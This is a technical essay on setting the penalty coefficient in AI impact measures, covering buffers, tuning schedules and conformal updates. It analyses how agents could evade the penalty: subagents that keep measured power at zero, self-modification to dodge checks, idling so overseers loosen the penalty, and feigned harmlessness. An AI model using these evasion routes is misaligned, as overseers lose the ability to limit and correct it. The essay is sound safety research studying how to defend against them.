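He concluded that the own-reward formulas were more like two older ideas for restraining an optimizer, and he preferred those because they are simpler. A satisficing agent accepts any option whose expected reward reaches a set threshold, instead of looking for the best one. A quantilizing agent starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. Like an agent penalized by kV∗(s), both hold back from doing as well as they could, and neither method measures power.

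Satisficing and quantilization restrain an agent in different ways. A satisficer with a threshold of 10 could stay at the workbench, but it could just as readily fetch the machines. Turner later proved that satisficers, like optimal agents, statistically tend to favor larger sets of options, so a threshold alone doesn't protect against power-seeking. Quantilization offers a firmer guarantee. If a person would do something catastrophic once in a million times, an agent choosing from the top tenth of that person's actions would do it at most ten times in a million. However, the agent can do little that a person wouldn't have done. Neither method includes a coefficient at which the agent switches from inaction to taking everything.

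Krakovna proposed a test that would settle whether the own-reward penalty has a useful middle setting. The task would be to put a strawberry on a plate, which Turner had used as his standard example of a modest job for a superintelligent agent. In the test environment, the agent could do the task without taking over the world, do it while taking over the world, or do nothing. To pass, it would have to do the task without taking over at some λ, instead of switching straight from takeover to inaction as λ rises.

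In a simple version of this problem, everything is deterministic, waiting changes nothing, and the agent earns 1 point when the strawberry reaches the plate, which ends the episode. The takeover route takes five steps and the harmless route takes ten. Equation 5 penalizes the agent by about λ each time it gets one step closer to the reward than it would have been by waiting. On the takeover route, this penalty applies to the first four steps but not the last. The harmless route has to close at least the same distance, so it incurs at least four penalties and earns the point later. The agent therefore never chooses the harmless route. It takes over the world when λ is below about 0.25 and does nothing when λ is above that.

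Control of the world adds nothing to the penalty in this example, because an agent whose goal is one strawberry can't get more than 1 point however powerful it becomes. If the harmless route were shorter and equally reliable, the agent would take it even with λ at zero.

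## How the required coefficient moves as rewards and capabilities grow

No harmful action is worthwhile when λ is at least B ÷ κ, where B is the largest advantage in reward that any action has over doing nothing and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. A designer who wants to set λ once has to know how both quantities change as the agent improves. Suppose a later version can do everything an earlier one could, for the same rewards and penalties, and some new things besides. B is a maximum over the available actions, so new actions can raise it but never lower it. κ is a minimum over the harmful ones, so new actions can lower it but never raise it. B ÷ κ therefore stays the same or rises with every improvement, even if the unit of power stays fixed. (If the unit is everything the agent can attain, the sufficient λ also grows with that total.)

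The λ needed in practice can still fall, because a better agent may find a better harmless way to do its task, which reduces the extra reward from a harmful plan. Greater capability helps the designer when it improves harmless plans faster than harmful ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

### A plan worth 10^1000

When Turner published his analysis of the coefficient, a reader objected that an agent might find a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, and that no plausible λ would deter the agent from pursuing it. The reader suggested a hard limit on impact instead. Turner replied that utility lies between 0 and 1.

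This answers the objection if the bound applies to the agent's total reward, because B is then at most 1 for every later version, however many plans it discovers. But designers often bound the reward for each step instead, and the largest possible total then grows with the discount factor γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999, so that the agent can manage longer projects, makes that maximum 100 times as large without any change to the reward function.

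Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a similar relationship for agents that must reach a goal without entering states the designer has marked as unsafe. They calculate how large the penalty for entering an unsafe state must be to keep the agent as safe as possible, whatever its task reward:

(largest reward per step − smallest reward per step) × D ÷ C

D is the longest time, in expected steps, that the agent can take to reach an end state. C measures how much control the agent has, and is roughly the smallest difference that switching between two plans makes to the chance of ending safely. With rewards between 0 and 1, a D of 100 and a C of 1, the penalty must exceed 100. If switching plans changes the chance of a safe ending by only one percentage point, C is 0.01 and the penalty must exceed 10,000. A more capable agent will probably take on longer tasks and choose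 among more plans, some of which differ only slightly in risk, so D can rise and C can fall, and both changes increase the required penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' learning algorithm sets the penalty to the gap between the best and worst values the agent has learned to expect, so the penalty rises as the agent discovers better plans.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty for failure is always enough if the reward is bounded and failure, once unavoidable, arrives within some maximum time T. Any larger penalty also works and, in theory, does not harm the agent's performance, because a safe plan never incurs it. But most useful plans incur some power penalty, so a λ chosen for a far stronger future agent may leave the present one idle.

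The penalty in Massiani and colleagues' theorem also has to grow with 1 ÷ γ^T, because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives late. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a delay T of 50 steps, 1 ÷ γ^T is about 194. A power penalty largely avoids this problem because the agent incurs it when it gains power, usually before using that power.

An agent whose total score is bounded still has some reason to seize resources. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, worried about an AI that finishes its task and then uses up the world's resources to be surer of its measurements. Suppose a robot scores 1 for making 1,000 paperclips and is 99.9% sure it has made them. Taking over some laboratories to check the count might raise its confidence to 99.9999%, which would add about 0.001 to its expected score. If the takeover counts as 100 units, a λ of 0.00001 is enough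 to prevent it. A bounded score is more dangerous when harmless plans fall well short of the maximum. If the task is to cure a disease and the best harmless plan has a 30% chance of success, a takeover that guaranteed success would add 0.7, and λ would have to be about 700 times as large.

### A cap on the total

This example compares several ways of limiting B. A robot can make 1,000 paperclips by a harmless plan that counts as 1 unit of power, or it can seize other people's factories, which counts as 100 units. The seizure would yield more clips as the robot improves. The table shows the range of λ in which the robot follows the harmless plan.

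| Task reward for n clips | Seizure yields 10,000 | Seizure yields 1 million | Seizure yields 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 91 to 1,000 | None | None |
| n, up to a cap of 2,000 | 10.1 to 1,000 | 10.1 to 1,000 | 10.1 to 1,000 |
| ln(1 + n) | 0.02 to 6.9 | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.21 to 6.9 |
| 1 − e^(−n/1,000) | 0.004 to 0.63 | 0.004 to 0.63 | 0.004 to 0.63 |

With an uncapped reward, a λ of 500 fails once the seizure would yield more than about 50,500 clips. With the cap, the same λ works in every column.

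The cap's drawback is that work beyond it earns nothing. If the robot improves until its harmless plan could make a million clips, it still has no reason to make more than 2,000. The designer could set a higher cap from the start, but while the harmless plan makes only 1,000 clips, a workable λ exists only if the cap is below 100,000, because the seizure counts for 100 times as many units as the harmless plan. The designer therefore has to predict roughly what the agent will be able to achieve harmlessly.

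Resetting the count for each task would keep the robot working, but it could then earn up to 2,000 points on every task. If it plans across tasks, its total has no cap. Resetting is safe only if the robot doesn't care about rewards from later tasks, and designers would have to train it not to care.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes bringing an AI close to its maximum instead. If an AI wants something easy to provide, such as a high score, its developers would provide nearly all of it unless they caught the AI undermining them, and add a small bonus for good work. An AI promised 99% of its maximum for cooperating has little to gain from a takeover, so it would attempt one only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise, or about 89% if that confidence is 90%.

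Guaranteeing an AI 0.99 doesn't widen the range of workable coefficients if the AI is sure of both success and payment. It leaves only 0.01 to gain from either useful work or takeover, so the upper and lower limits of the range both fall by a factor of 100. Redwood Research acknowledges that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

### Diminishing returns

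The logarithm in the table has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that a λ of 1 works in all three columns. With that λ, the robot would seize the factories only if doing so yielded at least about 10^46 clips, which, at a gram each, would weigh more than the Milky Way. The logarithm of 10^1000 is about 2,303, so even a tiny λ would deter the reader's plan, which has an impact of 10^50. This protection depends on the reward tracking physical paperclips. An agent that could tamper with its own counter might record any number, and beyond about 10^300 clips no λ keeps the robot on its harmless plan.

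The curve in the last row, 1 − e^(−n/1,000), flattens out below 1, so it limits B as firmly as a cap does while still giving some credit for extra work. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends this shape for how AI systems value resources, as part of a plan to pay them to cooperate. Its main example is an AI whose utility for w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). The AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A promise of about $394 is enough to make it prefer cooperating. Since no amount of wealth is worth more than 1 to this AI, the size of the universe barely affects the calculation. With a curve that flattens 10,000 times more slowly, the required payment is about $3.94 million.

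As Forethought points out, paying an AI to cooperate fails if the AI thinks a successful takeover is more likely than being paid. If it puts those chances at 99% and 98%, no payment is large enough. A small power penalty could deal with such a case, because for a well-paid AI the expected utility of a takeover is only about 0.01 higher than that of cooperating. If a takeover gains 100 units of power, a λ slightly above 0.0001 would make cooperating the better choice.

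Too much risk aversion makes small, likely gains from theft more tempting, and a power penalty deters such thefts less well than it deters a takeover. Forethought compares a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating with a 99% chance of stealing $10. The AI in the main example would cooperate. An AI with a utility of 1 − e^(−w) would steal, because $10 already gives it almost its maximum utility. The theft adds about 0.48 to its expected utility but hardly changes its power. If the theft counts as 0.1 units of power, λ must be at least 4.8, far more than was needed to prevent the takeover.

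With this curve, a fixed λ also becomes too strong as the agent succeeds. Forethought favors the curve partly because an AI's attitude to a given gamble stays the same as it gets richer. Its existing wealth shrinks every difference in utility by the same factor, which leaves its choices unchanged, but a power penalty doesn't shrink. Once the robot in the table has made 10,000 clips, the next 1,000 are worth about 1/22,000 of what the first 1,000 were, so it stops working at any λ in the original range.

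Developers may not be able to produce the intended curve. In the forum discussion *risk averse ais*, a proponent of the idea was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, especially in situations far from their training. A critic objected that some things people want from AI, such as help in coordinating a slowdown of AI development, conflict with this kind of risk aversion.

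### Ranking low impact above the task

In the corrigibility design by Nayebi, low impact ranks above a bounded task reward. Let α₄ be the weight on low impact and α₅ the weight on the task. The task reward lies between −M and M, and c is the smallest penalty, other than zero, that any action can have. Low impact always takes priority if

α₄ ÷ α₅ > 2M ÷ c

The ratio on the left corresponds to λ, and 2M on the right is the largest difference the task reward can make. The condition is therefore a version of λ > B ÷ κ in which every action with a nonzero penalty counts as harmful.

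For example, suppose M is 1 and the designer measures impact by averaging the changes in ten auxiliary goals, each of which is either attainable or not. An action that definitely changes one of them has a penalty of 0.1, so α₄ must be more than 20 times α₅. Nayebi's other conditions rank truthfulness, access to the off-switch and deference to people above low impact. Weights of 34 for deference, 23 for the off-switch, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 1 for the task would satisfy all the conditions.

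But the penalty is based on the agent's beliefs, and a more capable agent can make finer predictions. If it can tell that an action changes the chance of attaining one goal by 0.1 percentage points, the penalty is 0.0001, and α₄ must be more than 20,000 times α₅. Nayebi assumes that the penalty can take only a finite number of values, so there is a smallest one, but it may change from one version of the agent to the next.

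These conditions cover a single decision. When an agent makes many, breaking a rule now can affect every later reward, so Nayebi's theorem requires each safety margin to exceed

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + α₅M) × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

where α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the weights on deference, the off-switch and truthfulness. The margin for deference is always less than 2α₁. Once γ reaches 1/2, the last factor, γ ÷ (1 − γ), is at least 1, so the required margin is more than 2α₁ and no choice of weights can satisfy the theorem. Nayebi notes that raising the weights isn't enough in this range and suggests clipping rewards. Clipping the task reward can't help, though, because the condition fails even when M is zero. For low impact, Nayebi's own limit on γ is 1/3 or less.

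An agent with a discount factor γ of 1/2 values a reward ten steps away at less than a thousandth of an immediate one, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead. Nayebi's list of future work includes schemes that widen the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1.

A designer could instead drop the weights, compare plans by their power penalty first, and use the task reward only to break ties. B then has no effect, and even a utility of 10^1000 can't make up for a larger penalty. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, provide learning algorithms for ranked objectives and prove that they converge to the best plan under the ranking. But a strict ranking prefers an infinitesimal gain on the first objective to a large gain on the second, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains. If every useful action changes the agent's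 power slightly, the agent therefore does nothing. The designer could treat all penalties below some threshold as zero, but would then need to know how much power is harmless, as with a hard limit.

### Harm with no penalty

All these remedies deal with the reward side of the calculation. They don't help with a harmful action whose penalty is zero, which no λ can deter.

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes one way an agent could keep its penalty at zero. A robot in a grid world earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and the designer measures its power by how soon it could reach a red one. The robot builds a second robot, a subagent, and programs it to do nothing for two turns and whatever it likes after that. While it builds the subagent, the first robot could still reach the red button just as quickly, so its measured power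 never changes. It then does nothing, which is never penalized when the designer compares each action with doing nothing for that step, while the subagent pursues the blue button without restriction. In more complicated worlds, the first robot would program the subagent to help or hinder it just enough to keep its measured power constant if the first robot ever started pursuing the red button.

In Krakovna's example, an AI system causes a catastrophe without gaining power. The system works in a biology laboratory, where it earns its reward by designing new viruses, and it carelessly lets one escape, causing a pandemic that kills most or all life on the planet. If the pandemic doesn't make the system better at earning its reward, an own-reward penalty doesn't apply to it. The penalty does apply to reading biology textbooks, because that makes the system better at designing viruses. Raising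 λ would therefore discourage the reading without helping to prevent the escape.

A measure that misses one of these harms may detect the other. An own-reward penalty would count building the subagent as a gain in power if the robot could then earn more reward by leaving the subagent to work. A penalty based on auxiliary rewards would register the pandemic if those rewards depended on living people or animals. A designer could add the two penalties, but useful actions would often incur both, and there may be harms that neither measure detects.

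Greater capability can also push κ towards zero without reaching it. Armstrong argues that an intelligent agent can satisfy many constraints at once, and that the subagent only has to make the penalty smaller than it would otherwise be. In his *Appendix*, he adds that a powerful subagent would have many ways of keeping the penalty very low. The agent may not even need a subagent. In one layout, the robot incurs a penalty for coming within eight squares of the red button, because it could turn aside and press the button. If it first disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can walk straight past without a penalty.

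Running more copies of an agent can also raise the required coefficient. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many systems could together have a large impact even if each has little impact alone. Suppose 1,000 copies divide up a harmful plan that counts as 40 units, and each earns the full reward of 1 when the plan succeeds. If each copy is penalized only for its 0.04-unit share, the sufficient λ rises from 0.025 to 25. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but they regard this as a patch for one problem rather than a general solution.

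### When one coefficient lasts

B can grow without limit and still not require a larger λ, provided the penalties on harmful plans grow at least as fast. One fixed λ prevents every later version of the agent from choosing a harmful plan if four conditions hold for each version:

- Doing nothing is always possible, harmless and free of penalty.
- Every harmful plan has a penalty greater than zero.
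- Every harmful plan's extra reward over doing nothing, divided by its penalty, is less than λ.
- The agent estimates rewards and penalties accurately and follows the plan with the highest U − λI.

If doing nothing is the agent's only harmless plan, the limit on reward per unit of penalty is necessary as well as sufficient, apart from ties. If the agent has a harmless plan that is better than doing nothing, a smaller λ may be enough. To remain useful too, each version of the agent needs a useful, harmless plan that earns more than λ per unit of penalty.

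The table applies the safety conditions to several cases. The unit of power is fixed except where the table states otherwise.

| Case | As the agent improves | Does one λ last? |
|---|---|---|
| Total score between 0 and 1, harmful plans count as at least 10 units | Extra reward never exceeds 1 | Yes, if above 0.1 |
| Reward between 0 and 1 per step, γ fixed at 0.996, harmful plans count as at least 10 units | Extra reward never exceeds 250 | Yes, if above 25 |
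| The same, but developers keep raising γ towards 1 | Extra reward has no limit | No |
| Reward is the logarithm of output, with no limit on output | Extra reward grows slowly, without limit | No, but it may last a long time |
| Unlimited reward, own-reward penalty in a fixed unit | Reward and penalty grow together | Yes, for harm that requires a gain in power |
| Unlimited reward, own-reward penalty divided by everything the agent can attain | Reward outgrows the penalty | No |
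| A harmful plan that leaves measured power unchanged | Penalty stays at zero | No |

The same λ remains sufficient without a limit on reward only under the own-reward penalty in a fixed unit. But under this penalty, gains in power of every size stop being worthwhile at nearly the same λ, so a coefficient that prevents a takeover also prevents most useful preparation.

A designer can cap the total score, fix the discount factor and freeze the unit, but checking the penalties on harmful plans is much harder because the conditions cover unforeseen plans available to future agents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for what people want causes a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy with an astronomical amount of information. A task reward minus a penalty with a fixed λ is also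 a fixed objective, so the result suggests, without proving it for this case, that such a penalty would eventually fail too.

The same work proves that even a crude proxy can improve on present performance if designers limit the agent's capabilities enough. A designer who can't establish the four conditions for every future version could similarly rely on a given λ only up to the capability level at which they last tested it.

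## Starting strict and relaxing until the agent is useful

A designer who can't calculate a sufficient λ in advance can search for one. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner recommends starting with a tiny budget N, which means a very large λ because λ = 1/N. At that setting the agent does little or nothing. The designer then raises N in small steps, runs the agent at each one, and stops as soon as the agent does something useful. Turner wants to stop there because nobody knows which new plans a larger budget will allow until they try it.

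Armstrong and Levinstein described the same procedure for their own penalty in 2015, but thought it "does not seem especially safe" because the range of settings between those where the agent does nothing and those where it is dangerous might be so narrow that a designer would skip it. Turner's later analysis of the coefficient gives a condition under which this range has a guaranteed width.

### The buffer

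As λ falls, the agent becomes certain to prefer some useful plan to every useless one at a value called the useful threshold. The catastrophe threshold is the value at which a catastrophic plan could first become the agent's best option. Turner calls a set of plans α-buffered if the useful threshold is at least 1 + α times the catastrophe threshold. A buffer of 2 therefore means that λ can fall by a factor of three after the agent becomes useful before a catastrophic plan could become its best option.

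His Theorem 11 gives a way to guarantee a buffer without listing every plan. In his example, the most useful plan scores 0.3 more than the least useful one, and every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any useful plan. To calculate example thresholds, suppose that useful plans score between 0.4 and 0.7 on a task scored from 0 to 1, and that the highest-impact useful plan counts as 10 units of power and the lowest-impact catastrophe as 100.

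The best useful plan has a total of at least 0.7 − 10λ. A useless plan scores less than 0.4, and its penalty can only lower that. The best useful plan therefore beats every useless one once λ falls to (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ 10 = 0.03.

No score exceeds 1, so by the bound B ÷ κ no catastrophe can beat doing nothing until λ drops below 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. The agent is both useful and safe when λ is between 0.01 and 0.03, a factor of three, so the buffer is 2.

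In general, the useful threshold is the spread of scores among useful plans divided by the units of the costliest useful plan, and the catastrophe threshold is 1 divided by the units of the mildest catastrophe. Requiring the useful threshold to be at least 1 + α times the catastrophe threshold gives Turner's simple criterion:

(units of mildest catastrophe) ÷ (units of costliest useful plan) ≥ (1 + α) ÷ (spread of scores among useful plans)

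With a ratio of 10 and a spread of 0.3, α can be as large as 2. If the ratio is below about 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3), the criterion doesn't guarantee any safe range.

The earlier example of a useful plan with a reward of 0.3 and a penalty of 4 shows how closely the criterion fits. Doing nothing scored 0 there, so the spread is 0.3 if anything better than doing nothing counts as useful. If the catastrophe has a penalty of 40, the ratio of the two penalties is 10, and the criterion implies that the workable values of λ span a factor of three. They actually ran from 0.019 to 0.075, which is nearly a factor of four. If the catastrophe has a penalty of 10, the ratio is only 2.5, and no λ made the agent useful.

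The proof assumes the catastrophe gets a perfect score, so the designer doesn't need to know how much the task reward overrates it. It also treats all useful plans as equally acceptable, so the designer doesn't have to keep lowering λ to separate two plans with nearly equal scores.

A designer can widen the buffer by accepting lower-scoring plans as useful. If a plan scoring 0.1 counts as useful, the spread grows from 0.3 to 0.6 and the buffer from 2 to 5, provided the newly accepted plans incur no larger penalties than the others. But the search may then stop at a plan that scores only 0.1.

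### A refined figure of 3.5

The simple criterion compares catastrophes with doing nothing, although the agent also has useful plans to choose from. Turner's refined criterion compares the catastrophe with a useful plan that scores at least 0.4 and costs at most 10 units. To beat that plan, the catastrophe has to make up for 90 extra units with at most 0.6 of extra score, so λ must be below 0.6 ÷ 90, or about 0.0067. The ratio of the thresholds becomes

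(10 − 1) × 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 4.5

Turner reports this result as a buffer of 4.5. By his definition, the ratio is 1 + α, so the buffer is 3.5. In one of his practice problems, with the same impact ratio and useful scores from 0.5 to 0.7, the formula gives 3.6 and he correctly reports a buffer of 2.6.

Turner presents the refined criterion as always easier to satisfy than the simple one, but this is true only if the worst useful plan scores more than 1 divided by the impact ratio, which is 0.1 here. If it scores less, the simple criterion guarantees more. In this example, comparing the catastrophe with the best useful plan, which Turner doesn't do, works better than either criterion. The best useful plan scores 0.7, so λ must fall below 0.3 ÷ 90, or about 0.0033, for the catastrophe to beat it. That is a ninth of the useful threshold, which makes the buffer 8.

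### How large the steps can be

Lindner and colleagues note that designers often tune λ by starting high and reducing it until the agent behaves as they want. They object that a search with a fixed step size might always jump from inaction to unsafe behavior. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who spends a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then lands in the dangerous range on the next step.

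A designer who subtracts the same amount from λ at each step can easily step over the safe range. If the designer starts at λ = 100,000 and subtracts 0.1 each time, λ reaches 0.1 after 999,999 steps, and the next step takes it to zero, skipping the safe range of 0.01 to 0.03. Halving λ each time reaches 0.024, inside the range, after 22 steps. If the buffer is α, a designer who never divides λ by more than 1 + α can't step over the safe range. With a buffer of 2, for example, dividing by three is safe.

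Turner's version, which adds one to N at each step, also avoids the trap. Raising the budget from 1 to 2 halves λ, but raising it from 50 to 51 reduces λ by only 2%, so the steps get smaller as the danger grows. In the example, the agent is certain to be useful by N = 34, and no catastrophe beats doing nothing until N exceeds 100.

Armstrong and Levinstein's more serious objection is that there may be no safe range to find, however small the steps. People might report and discuss the fact that the AI had done something, and this might affect economic policy, philosophy or AI development. If the AI can foresee this, even its smallest useful act has a large impact. The ratio in Turner's criterion is then close to 1, and the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

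Armstrong and Levinstein therefore prefer not to penalize the effects people want. In one of their examples, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it were switched off, the recommendation would be made at random. The designers compare only worlds in which the recommended stock turns out to do best. The AI is then not penalized for making a good choice far more likely, but the rest of the world must look as it would have after a lucky guess. This approach requires designers to say in advance which effects they want, whereas loosening λ doesn't.

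### The first setting

A buffer is a ratio, so a designer can't choose a starting setting from it alone. Turner illustrates this with an exercise in which a team has proved that its agent has a buffer of 1 and plans to start with 1/λ equal to 1 and increase it modestly. The team has reason to delay the launch because nobody has shown that the first setting is safe.

Suppose the measure of power gives readings a thousand times smaller than before, so the highest reading for a useful plan is 0.01 units and the lowest for a catastrophe is 0.1. The impact ratio is still 10 and the buffer is still 2, but the safe range now runs from 10 to 30. An agent that starts at λ = 1 gets 0.69 from the best useful plan and 0.9 from a catastrophe with a perfect score, so its first run is catastrophic. Running the agent is therefore not a safe way to find out whether the first setting is strict enough.

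Turner's solution is to set the budget in paperclip units, starting at one and adding one at a time. The first setting is safe if every catastrophe has a measured impact above one unit. This is a much weaker assumption than any about the impact ratio, but it fails if the measure misses a catastrophe entirely.

With an absolute unit, a designer who trusts their estimates could skip the search. Turner says that four numbers are enough to get a reasonable plan on the first try: the impact of the mildest catastrophe, the impact of the costliest useful plan, and the best and worst scores among useful plans. In the example, these numbers give λ = 0.03. Loosening the penalty step by step suits designers who trust their estimate of the ratio more than their estimates of the two impacts.

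### When the agent changes

Theorem 11 covers a fixed, finite set of plans. The following example, which is not Turner's, tests the procedure on an agent that changes. Suppose a team sets λ = 0.012, near the bottom of the safe range, and then upgrades the agent. The new version can still carry out all the old plans, but it has also found a catastrophic plan that counts as only 30 units, perhaps because it is better at keeping its measured power down. This lowers the impact ratio from 10 to 3.

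| λ | Best useful plan (0.7, 10 units) | Old catastrophe (1, 100 units) | New catastrophe (1, 30 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.40 | −2.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.012 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.64 |

The simple criterion now gives 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is less than 1, so it no longer guarantees any safe range. The refined one gives exactly 1, which leaves no buffer. Losing the guarantee doesn't necessarily lead to catastrophe, and the table shows that the agent still chooses the useful plan at λ = 0.02. But it chooses the catastrophe at 0.012, the setting the team had tested, because the new plan becomes optimal once λ drops below 0.015.

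An old λ is therefore an untested setting for a new model, even if the task and the penalty formula are the same. The designer needs to go back to the strict end and search again in smaller steps. With the old buffer of 2, the team could divide λ by three each time. Starting from 1, dividing by three takes λ from 0.037, where the new agent may still be idle, to 0.012, where it chooses the catastrophe. Halving would reach 0.0156, where the useful plan is still ahead by about 0.01. This is harder with an agent that keeps learning while in use, because its plans change without a new release to prompt another search.

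The ratio can also fall because the agent predicts larger penalties for useful plans. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world, where small actions can greatly affect things like the weather, an agent with better foresight will see that its ordinary actions change a great deal. The designer then has to lower λ to get any work done, and the weaker penalty may no longer prevent real harm. If foresight raised the largest penalty among the useful plans from 10 units to 40 while the mildest catastrophe stayed at 100, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5. This problem affects a power penalty less than a penalty on every physical change, because a different weather pattern needn't make the agent better or worse at achieving goals.

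A better harmless plan would widen the buffer again. If the upgraded agent finds one that scores 0.9 for 10 units, the spread rises to 0.5, and even a ratio of 3 gives a buffer of 0.5.

Lindner and colleagues suggest testing each new design in a sequence of environments that increasingly resemble real use. In their example, designers run a trading system first on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Such tests could expose a bad λ with little harm, but only if the dangerous plan is available in the test.

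### Estimating the ratio

A team can learn about one term of the ratio by recording the penalty, in units, for each useful plan the agent carries out. The other term depends on the mildest catastrophe, and the only direct way to measure its impact is to let it happen. Designers can list catastrophes and estimate their penalties, but each estimate gives only an upper limit on the mildest one's penalty, because a catastrophe they haven't thought of might have a smaller one.

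Turner accepts that reasoning about the ratio will remain informal, but argues that it at least concerns the right quantity, whereas a designer without the theorem can only hope that the penalty is severe enough. This is a fair point, because the theorem replaces a vague question about λ with the specific question of whether any catastrophe could count for less than ten times as much as the work the designer wants done. Answering that question still takes judgment. In a later discussion, Turner said that designers should reach reasonable plans before the penalty is loose enough to allow power-seeking, and acknowledged that his idealized account had glossed over this detail.

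The stopping rule also relies on people noticing what the agent has done. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that the safe range may be unstable, and that overseers may not realize they have left it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they can't. If a harmful plan looked useful, the overseers would take it as a success and keep the setting that produced it, since the procedure stops at the first useful behavior.

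### An agent that waits

So far we have assumed that the agent doesn't know its designers are adjusting λ. A reader of Turner's 2018 proposal objected that an agent with bad goals would do nothing until it was "far, far too late". If doing nothing leads people to raise the agent's budget, then inaction already brings it a large gain in power, and it will act only when acting offers a comparable gain.

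Turner gave three replies. First, the agent judges its future plans by its present budget, not by the one it may have later. Second, a larger budget isn't a gain in power as he measures it, because the goals he uses to measure power don't include the penalty, so loosening it doesn't help with any of them. Third, agents with different budgets in effect pursue different objectives, so a strict version has no reason to hold back for the sake of a looser one.

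The first reply matters most, and whether it works depends on how the agent accounts for its later self. Suppose λ is 0.03, so the best useful plan is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the agent waits, it expects its later self, under a weaker penalty, to carry out a catastrophe that earns a perfect score and counts as 100 units. Penalized at the present λ, that outcome is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent prefers to act now.

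But suppose the agent treats its later self as part of the outside world, as the robot with a subagent did. Whatever that later self does then counts as what happens after a no-op, so it carries no penalty. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its later self will earn a full score, waiting is worth 0.5, more than the 0.4 it gets from acting. It won't begin useful work until λ falls below 0.02. If it thinks the chance is above 70%, it prefers waiting to useful work at every λ. The designers see an idle agent, conclude that the penalty is still too strict, and loosen it again.

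Theorem 11 doesn't cover this case, because its proof assumes that useless plans score poorly, and waiting now scores highly and incurs no penalty. Designers could try to prevent waiting by training a fresh agent at each setting and giving it no information about the schedule, though a capable agent might guess it. For agents that wait out the end of an epoch, Turner suggests that people commit in advance to shutting down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then resumes acting. That wouldn't suit a search that starts strict, because a well-behaved agent also does nothing until the penalty is loose enough.

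Turner also considered an agent that pretends to be harmless. He argued that an agent with a small budget would do its best within it, because versions with different budgets wouldn't cooperate without communicating. The reader doubted this, and Turner conceded that they might cooperate, maintaining only that this wouldn't let them avoid the penalty.

### The temptation to keep loosening

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that the procedure would tempt people to abuse it through greedy reasoning. He later compared it to giving people a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other, and trusting them to leave it near the safe end. Turner agreed that the danger was real.

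The example shows why it is hard to know when to stop. An agent that has just become useful may be following the plan that scores 0.4, and lowering λ further would make it switch to the one that scores 0.7. Every reduction up to that point has either changed nothing or made the agent more useful. The next switch is to the catastrophic plan, and the team can't tell from the agent's earlier behavior that this reduction will be different.

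Competition adds to the temptation to loosen the penalty too far. Turner's reasons for pessimism about impact measures include pressure to cut corners, the extra training time a slow search requires, and the possibility that the first developer to loosen the penalty too far, or to drop it, "ends the game". If 20 developers each independently had a 2% chance of going too far, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 33%.

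Demski would prefer a theory that identifies the best setting, or methods such as quantilization. But quantilization also has a setting to choose, the fraction of actions the agent picks from, and a smaller fraction makes the agent both more capable and less safe.

Turner replied that he knew of no robust, automatic way to find the lowest workable and safe level of impact without building in human values. He preferred raising N step by step to using a method with no adjustable number, because nobody would know beforehand how much impact an agent built with that method would tolerate. Raising N gradually at least lets designers learn from experience.

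In a scenario from *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, the penalty is loosened in response to evidence. An AI that is learning human values starts with low-impact tasks, such as laundry and dishes, and takes on tasks as consequential as running a corporation only once it understands human culture and philosophy well enough. This would remove the overseers' temptation to loosen the penalty just to get more output. But the timing would then depend on the agent's own confidence, and an agent that had misunderstood human values could be as confident as one that had learned them correctly.

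## Adjusting the coefficient from observed harm

Overman and Bayati's method adjusts λ for as long as the agent runs. It raises λ after a harm and lowers it slightly after a safe step, so nobody has to calculate a sufficient coefficient beforehand. When a team instead lowers λ until its agent is useful, the value then stays fixed, whatever situations the agent later encounters.

### The update rule

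At each step the system carries out the action with the largest U − λΔ, where U is the action's task score and Δ is its penalty, the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for the baseline. Someone then records a loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1 for full harm, and the system updates the coefficient:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

The target α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full harm raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe steps cancel one harm, so λ holds steady on average only when one step in 20 is harmful, which is the 5% target.

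The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which used it to steer a simulated robot through a crowd. Overman and Bayati apply it to overseers' scores because nobody can compute attainable values for a language model working on real software. The scores need no unit, since λ adjusts to their scale.

### How many harms the guarantee permits

Let λ₀ be the starting coefficient and λ̄ the coefficient at and above which the agent always chooses the baseline. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first t + 1 steps is at most

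α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) ÷ (t + 1)

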